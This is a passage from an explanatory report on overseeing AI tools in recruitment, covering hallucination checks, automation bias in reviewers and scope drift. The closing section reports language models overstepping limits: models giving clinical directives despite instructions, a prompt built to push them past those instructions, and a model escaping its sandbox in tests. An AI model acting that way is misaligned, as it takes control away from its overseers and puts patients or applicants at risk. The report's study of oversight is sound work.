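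The last step checks for omissions. A person can do all of this in a few minutes, and software can do it for every application. The cheaper programs use an entailment model, a fairly small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* warns that such methods can fail when the false claim stays on topic, as "two years of payroll experience" does.

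Larger language models do better, but still make many mistakes. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator and several models each labelled the same 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful to the source or not. The best model, Qwen3-32B, gave a different label from the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The worst, a small Llama model, differed on up to 29%. Both are well behind the best current models, and some of the differences may be the annotator's mistakes.

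When real errors are rare, even a checker with a 10% error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool's 1,000 monthly summaries contain five sentences each, and that 30 of the 5,000 sentences are wrong. A checker that errs 10% of the time in both directions would catch 27 of the 30. It would also flag 497 of the 4,970 correct sentences, so only about one flag in 20 would mark a real error. At a minute per flag, recruiters would spend nearly nine hours a month on them. That is still far less than the 83 hours it would take to read every CV, provided that recruiters stay equally careful through all the flags.

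### Rules for names, dates and numbers

The date check suggested earlier needs no language model. A program extracts every date range from the payroll jobs on the CV, merges any that overlap, adds up the years and compares the total with the figure in the summary. The applicant's two jobs, from 2019 to 2023 and from 2023 to 2026, come to seven years, so a summary that gives the figure as two years fails the check. For names, the program checks that every employer and qualification in the summary also appears in the CV. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) traces this idea to older work on summarisation, where an early large-scale study found hallucinated content in more than 30% of generated summaries.

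Rules give the same result every time, and they don't need retuning when the model provider updates its model. But they only catch errors that someone thought to write a rule for. A name check would pass "payroll diploma" because those words are in the CV, and would miss that the candidate hasn't finished the course. If the software misreads a two-column PDF, a rule may pass a wrong answer because it checks the answer against the same garbled text the model used.

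In the radiology study, Eminovic and colleagues tested 11 rules, including checks that a cited report existed and was the latest version. The rules blocked 196 actions, of which 71 (36%) would have been errors. One rule, which rejected any status claim without a defined check, caused half of the unnecessary blocks. Serious errors fell from 19.4% of attempts to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rules may work better in recruitment, because adding up dates on a CV is simpler than verifying a clinical record, but the system provider would have to measure that.

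### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

When a claim has no source to check against, the system provider can ask the model the same question several times. If the model is guessing, its answers will tend to vary. SelfCheckGPT (2023) looked for contradictions between these answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and co-authors set out in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only a subset of hallucinations, known as confabulations.

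The payroll applicant's experience makes a convenient example, although here a CV is available. The system provider sends the same question about it ten times and groups the answers by meaning. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, so "seven years" and "84 months" go together. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*, the entropy is

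*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Say that seven answers give seven years, two give two years and one gives five years. Then

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten have the same meaning, they form one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0.

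The score is zero whether all ten answers give seven years or all ten give two, because the formula uses only the sizes of the clusters. A model that misreads a CV the same way every time therefore looks as reliable as one that reads it correctly.

Consistent errors are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on seven datasets, with ten samples per question in most. Among the questions where the model hallucinated, the share with all samples in one cluster ranged from 39% for ambiguous trivia questions to 99% for summaries of synthetic financial texts, the dataset closest to CVs.

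The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 across the seven datasets, and was no better than chance on the financial summaries.

The way the software groups answers may explain part of this. Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by text similarity, and in one of their examples the wrong answer differs from the right one only in the year. A program that compares whole sentences could easily put "two years of payroll experience" and "seven years of payroll experience" in the same cluster. For dates and amounts, extracting the numbers and comparing those would be safer.

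Other signals sometimes did better. A measure that uses degrees of similarity between answers, instead of sorting them into clusters, reached 0.75 on the financial summaries with GPT-5.4, but only 0.47 with the older GPT-4.1-mini. The right detector therefore depends on the model, which is a serious drawback when another company can replace that model. Some APIs also return the probability that the model gave to each token, a word or piece of a word. A score based mainly on these probabilities ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 with GPT-5.4. If the API doesn't return them, the system provider can run the text through an open model, but as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that measures the open model's uncertainty rather than the original model's.

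Pawar and colleagues also measured how many hallucinations each method caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. When they raised that rate from 5% to 15%, the methods caught substantially more on three datasets but hardly any more on the financial summaries. For the recruitment tool, with 970 correct summaries a month, the same change would raise the number of false alarms from about 49 to about 146. Recruiters could therefore have three times as many false alarms to check and catch almost no more hallucinations. The system provider can find out whether this would happen only by testing on its own CVs.

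Ten versions of a 100-word summary will rarely agree in every detail. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a way to test one claim at a time. The software takes 25 new samples, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy across the three groups. If all 25 samples contradict the claim, the entropy is zero, just as it is when all 25 support it, although the claim is very probably wrong. The system provider should flag that case separately.

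Agreement between samples is weak evidence on hard questions too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed batches of 50 samples on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. That figure is dated because newer models get far more of these questions right, but a smaller check on more recent Claude models found similar overconfidence.

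### Asking a model from another company

A second company's model might not repeat the first one's consistent error. How much it helps depends on whether the two models tend to fail on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this exactly. If the models err at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

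*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models check whether an applicant has at least five years of payroll experience, and each is wrong for 3% of CVs, again an invented figure. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.03 × 0.03, or about one CV in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.26, that share rises by 0.26 × 0.03 × 0.97, to about 0.0085. Per 1,000 CVs, the second model would then miss eight or nine of the first model's 30 errors instead of one.

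The value of 0.26 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs from different model families, using readings of the models' internal activity. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.36, which would mean about 11 missed errors, so choosing another company's model helps a little in this example. In Gorbett and colleagues' own data, it made almost no difference. Both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time in pairs from different families and 9.8% of the time in pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text answers were false.

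Using more accurate models does not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of CVs and job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairings themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was not clearly different for models from the same company.

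Some of that correlation may be due to the human raters, since a questionable rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Even so, if an employer asks a second model whether the payroll applicant deserves a score of 58, agreement is only weak confirmation. Adding more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

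Disagreement between models is still worth acting on, because at least one of them must be wrong. The system provider can also look for contradictions within each model's answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair every claim with its opposite, such as "more than five years of experience" and "five years or less". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the provider can detect this without knowing the right answer. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs. If both also accept the true claim in six of those pairs, the check exposes six shared errors. It misses the other four because both models confidently reject the true claim, which makes their answers consistent.

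### Using a second model as judge

The system provider can show a second model both the CV and the summary and ask it for a verdict on each claim. This automates the comparison with the source, so it should catch more errors than asking both models the same question and taking a vote, but it can still miss errors that both models tend to make. On multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. They recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge on cases with known answers.

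Eminovic and colleagues tested a judge on top of their 11 rules. It reviewed each entry before the software saved it and sent doubtful ones back for revision. Serious errors fell further, from 16.7% of attempts to 13.2%. Together, the rules and the judge removed about a third of the original errors. But many of the interruptions were unnecessary, as only 191 of 595 blocks (32%) would have prevented an error. The models in that study could revise and resubmit their entries, but a recruitment tool that sent every such case to a person would waste about two-thirds of the reviews.

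Replacing the judge, a mid-sized open model, with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reduce errors any further, although the researchers tried this with only two of the six models. The remaining errors may have been hard to spot because they looked well supported. In the cases with a planted document, 58% of the erroneous statements cited that document as their source. Something similar could happen in hiring if the applicant's file included an old reference letter written after her first two years in payroll. A judge that checks only whether any document supports "two years" would find the letter and approve the summary, so it also has to check whether another document contradicts the claim.

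### What a reviewer should see for each flagged claim

If the tool warned only that a summary "may contain errors", the recruiter would have to repeat the whole comparison. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes detectors that can mark the exact words that lack support. The tool should show the evidence next to those words. For the payroll applicant, a useful flag would contain the following.

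| Item | What the recruiter sees |
|---|---|
| Claim | "two years of payroll experience", marked in the summary |
| Evidence | The two payroll jobs on the CV, 2019–2023 and 2023–2026, with the page open at that point |
| Type of problem | Contradicts the CV |
| Reason for the flag | The date rule adds the two jobs up to seven years |
| What depends on it | Score of 58, 41st place, CV not opened |

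Other types of error need different evidence. If the summary contains an invented degree, there is no passage to quote, so the tool should open the education section of the CV and say that it did not find the degree there. For an omission, it should show the sentence that the summary left out. If repeated sampling raised the flag, the tool should show the counts, such as "seven answers gave 7 years, two gave 2 years and one gave 5 years", which are far more useful to a recruiter than an entropy of 0.80.

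The reviewer should also see which claims no check could verify, because a summary without flags can be mistaken for a verified one. Eminovic and colleagues argue that human review should concentrate on those claims, since incorrect AI output can mislead reviewers too. Where documents disagree, the tool should show both passages, because a recruiter who sees only the old reference letter would have good reason to approve the mistake.

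## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Even a well-placed flag helps only if the recruiter reads it and corrects the summary. The earlier calculation used an invented figure of 70% for the share of errors that reviewers recognise in the files they check. Experiments with doctors and recruiters suggest that the real share varies widely with the task and with what the system shows alongside its output.

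### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias takes two forms. A recruiter may act on a wrong summary or overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it. Researchers first saw both errors in aviation. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, even professional pilots in flight simulators followed faulty prompts without cross-checking them, or failed to act on problems that the automation had missed.

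The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. A recruiter who distrusted every summary would be immune to automation bias, but the tool would be useless to her. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and co-authors proposed two measures of it, both of which require the person to answer once before seeing the advice:

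- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she adopted the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

A perfect reviewer would have a RAIR and an RSR of 100%. A reviewer who always followed the tool's advice would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero.

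Suppose, with invented figures, that a recruiter works out the payroll experience on each of 100 CVs before seeing the tool's answer. On 85 CVs, she and the tool are both right. On ten, she is wrong and the tool is right, and she adopts its figure for eight of them, a RAIR of 80%. On the other five, she is right and the tool is wrong, but she keeps her own figure for only two, an RSR of 40%. Her accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the tool alone was also right on 95 CVs, so her review did not reduce the error rate.

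### Three experiments with doctors

Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare an answer with an agreed diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

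Three assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole difference in scores came from the other three cases, the wrong advice lowered scores on those by about 28 points on average.

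The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors given flawed advice would have done better alone. It also had no group that went without the course. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that the trial therefore shows only that training failed to prevent the harm, not that training is useless.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied an assistant that made its own mistakes and cited its sources. In their experiment, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, following the same steps every time:

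1. The doctor answered alone.
2. The doctor saw the answer from CORA, an assistant built on the Llama-4 Scout model, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook.
3. The doctor rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer.
4. The doctor kept or changed the first answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time (relative AI reliance, or RAIR). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (relative self-reliance, or RSR), so they did not simply follow the AI.

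How well the doctors resisted wrong advice from CORA depended on the citations. When they saw no supporting passage, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When at least one passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, they kept theirs in only eight of 23 (34.8%). Trusting the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the rest. The doctors also adopted correct advice more often when a passage seemed to support it (76.9%, compared with 34% otherwise).

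The groups are small, so the true figure behind the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 53%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already doubted her first answer may have been more willing both to rate the passages as supportive and to change her answer. Some of the overall gain could come from seeing the question a second time, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

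Even so, the result complicates the earlier advice to show a recruiter the evidence beside each claim. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be on the right topic without establishing the answer. The payroll applicant's old reference letter would be an example.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and everyone's advice contained deliberate errors in three. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating, which was the average of assessments by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could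 be slight or substantial.

Because the group received both cues together, it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light also works only when the other models detect the error. They may detect an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would have made themselves, and models share many of their mistakes. The same display might therefore help less in a recruitment tool than it did in the trial.

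### Experiments with recruiters and lenders

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much borrowed money to return. They then trained models to predict who would do well, using data that included gender and nationality for the "generic" models but excluded them for the "fair" ones. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a generic model, a fair model or no model. They earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

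Even when a model clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always complying. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The generic model favoured men and Germans, and when professionals used it, their choices shifted against women and Italians.

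Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was a bigger problem than automation bias in their experiment. The overrides were not good oversight either, because people overrode the fair model partly to pick the kind of applicant they already preferred. In interviews for the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the group behind the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

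The task was artificial because the professionals saw six attributes and a set of grades for each applicant, with no CV and no fluent summary to persuade them. However, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model also changed the decisions of people screening CVs.

The experiment closest to the recruitment tool is an older one, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge applicants only on mathematical ability, for which he had test scores. Recruiters were randomly assigned no AI advice or advice from a weaker, a strong or a perfect system, and they knew which kind they had. Those with better AI spent less time on each CV, accepted its choices more automatically and were less accurate than those with the weaker system.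 The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference.

Dell’Acqua explains the result with a simple model. A recruiter reads a CV properly only if the risk of relying on the tool's signal is greater than the cost of reading. Let *s* be the tool's signal, between 0 and 1, *a* its precision and *p* the share of good applicants. The chance that an applicant is good is then

*P* = *s*ᵃ⁻¹*p* / [*s*ᵃ⁻¹*p* + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)]

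Suppose that half of all applicants are good, that an applicant's signal is 0.8, and that the effort of reading a CV is worth a tenth as much as a correct decision. With a precision of 2, *P* is 0.80. Accepting the applicant without reading the CV carries a 20% risk of error, which is more than 10%, so the recruiter reads it. With a precision of 3, *P* is 0.94 and the risk is 6%, so she doesn't. The model assumes that a recruiter who reads a CV always decides correctly, so the better tool raises her risk of error on this applicant from zero to 6%. Real recruiters misread CVs, so the loss should be smaller in practice.

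An employer would be unwise to buy a worse tool for this reason. But if the model provider improves the hosted model, recruiters may gradually pay less attention, even though nobody at the employer decided that they should.

### Review in live use

Studies of real work rarely count the errors that reviewers catch, because nobody knows the right answer for every case, so they measure other outcomes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment tasks at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, recruiters could examine a list of candidates recommended by AI or go straight to their own search of more than 180,000 CVs.

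The recruiters' own lists were fairer to women and men than the AI's list. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first examined the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates. Recruiters chose whether to look at the recommendations for each vacancy, often based on its difficulty or industry, so the vacancies may have differed in other ways. Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired, and one of the two researchers works there.

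These findings are more encouraging than the Joint Research Centre's, possibly because Jobindex hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters. The professionals in the Centre's experiment saw each applicant's gender and nationality. If this explains the difference, hiding irrelevant characteristics may improve fairness more than asking reviewers to ignore them.

Human intervention can also make decisions worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and co-authors, which found that more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average. This is only a correlation, and the study predates language models, but it is a reason not to treat a high number of overrides as proof of careful review.

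Sánchez describes two medical cases in which human review of AI output had different results. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise. In the second case, hundreds of US hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall accuracy.

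Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a person can easily check, such as a marked area on a scan. If it supplies a conclusion, checking it may take as much work as reaching it without AI. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the recruitment tool, whose summaries are much easier to check than its scores.

### How far the experiments apply at work

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be in practice. The advice in Qazi and colleagues' first trial was wrong in half the cases, compared with 3% of summaries in the recruitment example. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists saw suggestions presented as coming from AI, which were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced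 ones. Sánchez treats this as evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, not as an estimate of how often radiologists make mistakes in routine screening.

It is hard to say how rarer errors would change the result. They would do less harm in total, but a recruiter who has seen 100 correct summaries in a row may stop looking for errors, so she could catch a smaller share of them than she would in an experiment.

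Most participants also had a different task from an overseer's. They solved one problem at a time with the help of advice, and knew that the problem in front of them was the one that mattered. The recruiter, by contrast, gets 1,000 applications a month and opens 100. These experiments can inform an estimate of *r*, the share of errors a reviewer recognises in a file she checks, but they don't cover cases like the payroll applicant's, where nobody opens the CV.

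The settings were also simpler than real work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used static text cases or structured tasks instead of real-time consultations. Sessions of about an hour also cannot show how habits change over months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but later returned to their previous habits.

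The experiments are therefore more useful as a warning about assumptions than as a source of figures. If recruiters recognised 35% of the wrong summaries instead of 70%, all else being equal, comparing all 1,000 summaries with their CVs would correct about nine of the 30 errors a month instead of 19. An employer can't take its recruiters' recognition rate from dermatology, but it can measure that rate by placing known errors among real cases.

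### Deciding first and compulsory checks

Employers can choose from many measures against automation bias, but the evidence for them is uneven. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into questions for companies, such as whether the design deliberately slows reviewers down, what confidence scores reviewers see, and whether more than one person oversees each case.

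No study here shows that asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's output reduces errors, though the idea is sensible because it should stop the output from anchoring their judgment. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a trial by Everett and co-authors in which AI led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, whether it was used as a first or second opinion. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all decided first and still gave up correct answers. At Jobindex, the recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first produced the fairest lists.

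Deciding first also provides the data for calculating RAIR and RSR. Doing this for every application would take too long, but the employer's recruiters could read 40 randomly chosen CVs before seeing the summaries. At the assumed five minutes each, that would take a little over three hours.

Compulsory checks also have a mixed record. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had to rate every citation before they could revise an answer, but this did not protect them from misleading citations. They only had to choose between "Supports" and "Does not support", and a tired reviewer can do this without much thought. The recruitment tool could instead require the recruiter to enter the start and end dates of each payroll job before it shows its own figure, which she could not do without opening the CV. None of the studies here tested this version, and it would suit only a few important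 facts per application.

### Uncertainty displays and explanations

The traffic light has the best evidence of any measure in this group because Qazi and colleagues compared it with plain advice in a randomised trial. But their published summary gives a single score across all six cases, so it doesn't show what happened when the light was wrong. A green light on an incorrect summary could do the same damage as a citation that seems to support the summary. Until an employer has measured how often that happens with its own CVs, showing recruiters only the warnings would be safer.

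Explanations are a weaker safeguard. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabbour and co-authors in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Bokov and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues mention similar findings that citations increased people's stated trust in an answer even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

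### Training and time

The AI Act requires deployers to assign trained overseers, but the trials provide little evidence on how much training helps. Both of Qazi and colleagues' trials included only trained doctors, as did *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train some reviewers and not others, then give both groups the same wrong advice.

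In the meantime, an employer would probably do better to teach recruiters about its own tool than about AI in general. A general course explains that language models invent facts, but recruiters also need to know that this tool tends to drop jobs from two-column CVs, and which mistakes justify overriding it. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for this more specific guidance.

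None of these experiments varied the time people had for each case, so the evidence on time is indirect. The doctors in the first trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice, which suggests that time alone does not prevent this. Bokov and colleagues describe another trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, but took longer. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less time when they had better AI.

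An employer therefore has to monitor how long recruiters spend on each review, as well as how long the schedule allows. A recruiter who approves 60 summaries in ten minutes has spent an average of ten seconds on each, which is too short to compare it with the CV. Rushed approvals will become more common if managers reward speed.

### Job design

Checking a machine's work all day is monotonous, and bored people miss errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

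They preferred to focus on borderline answers, on mistakes they expected from the system's known weaknesses, or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. There is no reason to think that errors cluster in the enjoyable tests. Recruiters who choose which CVs to check might similarly pick the tidy one-page ones and skip the confusing ones, where the tool is more likely to fail.

From the discussions, Faas and colleagues identified four needs among overseers: a clear role, some insight into what the system can do, a meaningful contribution of their own, and contact with other overseers and the AI. They connect these needs with a general model of good work, in which work is stimulating, lets people develop mastery and act independently, involves others, and makes tolerable demands. They did not test whether jobs designed this way lead overseers to catch more errors. The workshops are relevant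 mainly to overseers' willingness to intervene, without which having the authority and time to do so is of no use.

Feedback would help with motivation and skill. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. An employer can tell a recruiter the same day whether she missed a wrong date, even though it can't tell her whether rejecting an applicant was a mistake.

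A second reviewer is another obvious measure, but a second recruiter who sees the first one's approval may simply follow it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. The second recruiter should therefore reach her own conclusion before the system shows her any verdict.

### Protecting reviewers' skill

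People who leave a task to a machine may become worse at doing it, and therefore at checking it. The direct evidence is limited to one study that Sánchez describes, from four endoscopy centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI for other procedures. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

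The study covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomised, so differences between patients or seasons could explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show whether the loss lasts or occurs in other kinds of work. Reading CVs takes less skill than spotting small growths on a moving image, so recruiters may have less skill to lose.

The World Economic Forum article proposes regular practice without the system, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. Sánchez suggests periodic tests of unaided performance, but notes that nobody knows how often they should take place. For the employer in the example, having each recruiter read 20 CVs a month without the tool would take only about 100 minutes of her time. Even if her skills would not have declined without this practice, the employer would know how long the work takes by hand and have people ready to do it when it needs to switch the tool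 off.

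## Scope drift: use beyond the intended purpose

A recruiter can correct every wrong date in a summary and still miss that the tool should not have been used to write it. If a manager uses the recruitment tool to decide which of her current staff to promote, the summaries may contain no errors, but nobody has tested whether the scores predict success in a more senior job.

### What counts as the intended purpose

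The European Commission's draft guidelines define a system's intended purpose under the AI Act as the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as set out in the instructions for use, sales material, other statements and technical documentation. Because sales material counts, a provider can widen the purpose without testing anything. If a brochure offered the recruitment tool for "all your talent decisions", promotions might fall within its intended purpose, even if the provider had tested it only on job applicants.

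An employer therefore needs to define the tool's scope more strictly than the brochure does, by the people, documents and decisions for which somebody has assessed it. Scope drift begins when use goes beyond these. Some drift is what the Act calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that a provider could have expected, such as a manager trying the tool on her own team.

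### Three routes, and why accuracy checks miss them

Drift can start with the staff, the organisation or the system itself.

| Who or what causes it | Recruitment example | What an accuracy check finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff put the tool to a new use | A recruiter asks which of two finalists is likely to stay longer | The reply describes both CVs correctly | Nobody has tested the tool's predictions of who will stay |
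| The organisation extends it to new groups or decisions | The employer scores current staff for promotion | The summaries match the staff records | The tests covered only job applicants |
| The system answers or acts outside its task | A summary ends with a suggested salary | The figure is within the pay scale | The tool has no role in setting pay, and nobody asked |

An accuracy reviewer compares the output with its source, and all three outputs would pass. To notice the drift, she would also need to know who made the request, for which decision, and what happened to the answer, none of which is in the summary on her screen. In the promotion case, she may never see the output, because it goes straight to the manager who asked for it. If the system can also take actions, she may be checking a shortlist when the problem is an email the system sent.

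### How often models leave their task

A medical study directly measured language models answering outside their limits. In the United States, software that gives clinicians a specific directive on diagnosis or treatment, or advises them in an emergency, counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices, had not authorised any language model for this purpose at the time of the study. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Llama-3 to stay within the limits for unregulated software. They then asked each model for advice in five clinical settings, five times per setting.

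On preventive care, every final answer stayed within the limits. When asked about emergencies such as cardiac arrest and sepsis, GPT-4 broke the limits in all 25 responses and Llama-3 in 13 of 25, by giving specific diagnoses or treatments. A further request, written to push the models past their instructions, succeeded in 80% of attempts with GPT-4 and 36% with Llama-3. Both models broke the limits more often on the plain emergency questions than on this request, so a user with an urgent problem could cause drift without trying to.

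The researchers judged every suggestion clinically appropriate. That seems too lenient, since they list aspirin as Llama-3's advice for a severe allergic reaction, but even so, a reviewer who checked only whether the advice was clinically sound would have approved many responses that broke the limits. The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025), suggests that formal clinical use would need regulation. Both models date from May 2024 and are long out of date, so the percentages don't show how current models behave. But the experiment shows why an employer should not rely on a sentence in the prompt to keep a tool within its purpose.

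Models that use other software can also go beyond their permissions. Developers usually run them in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. The result matters beyond specialist users because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the widely available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse.

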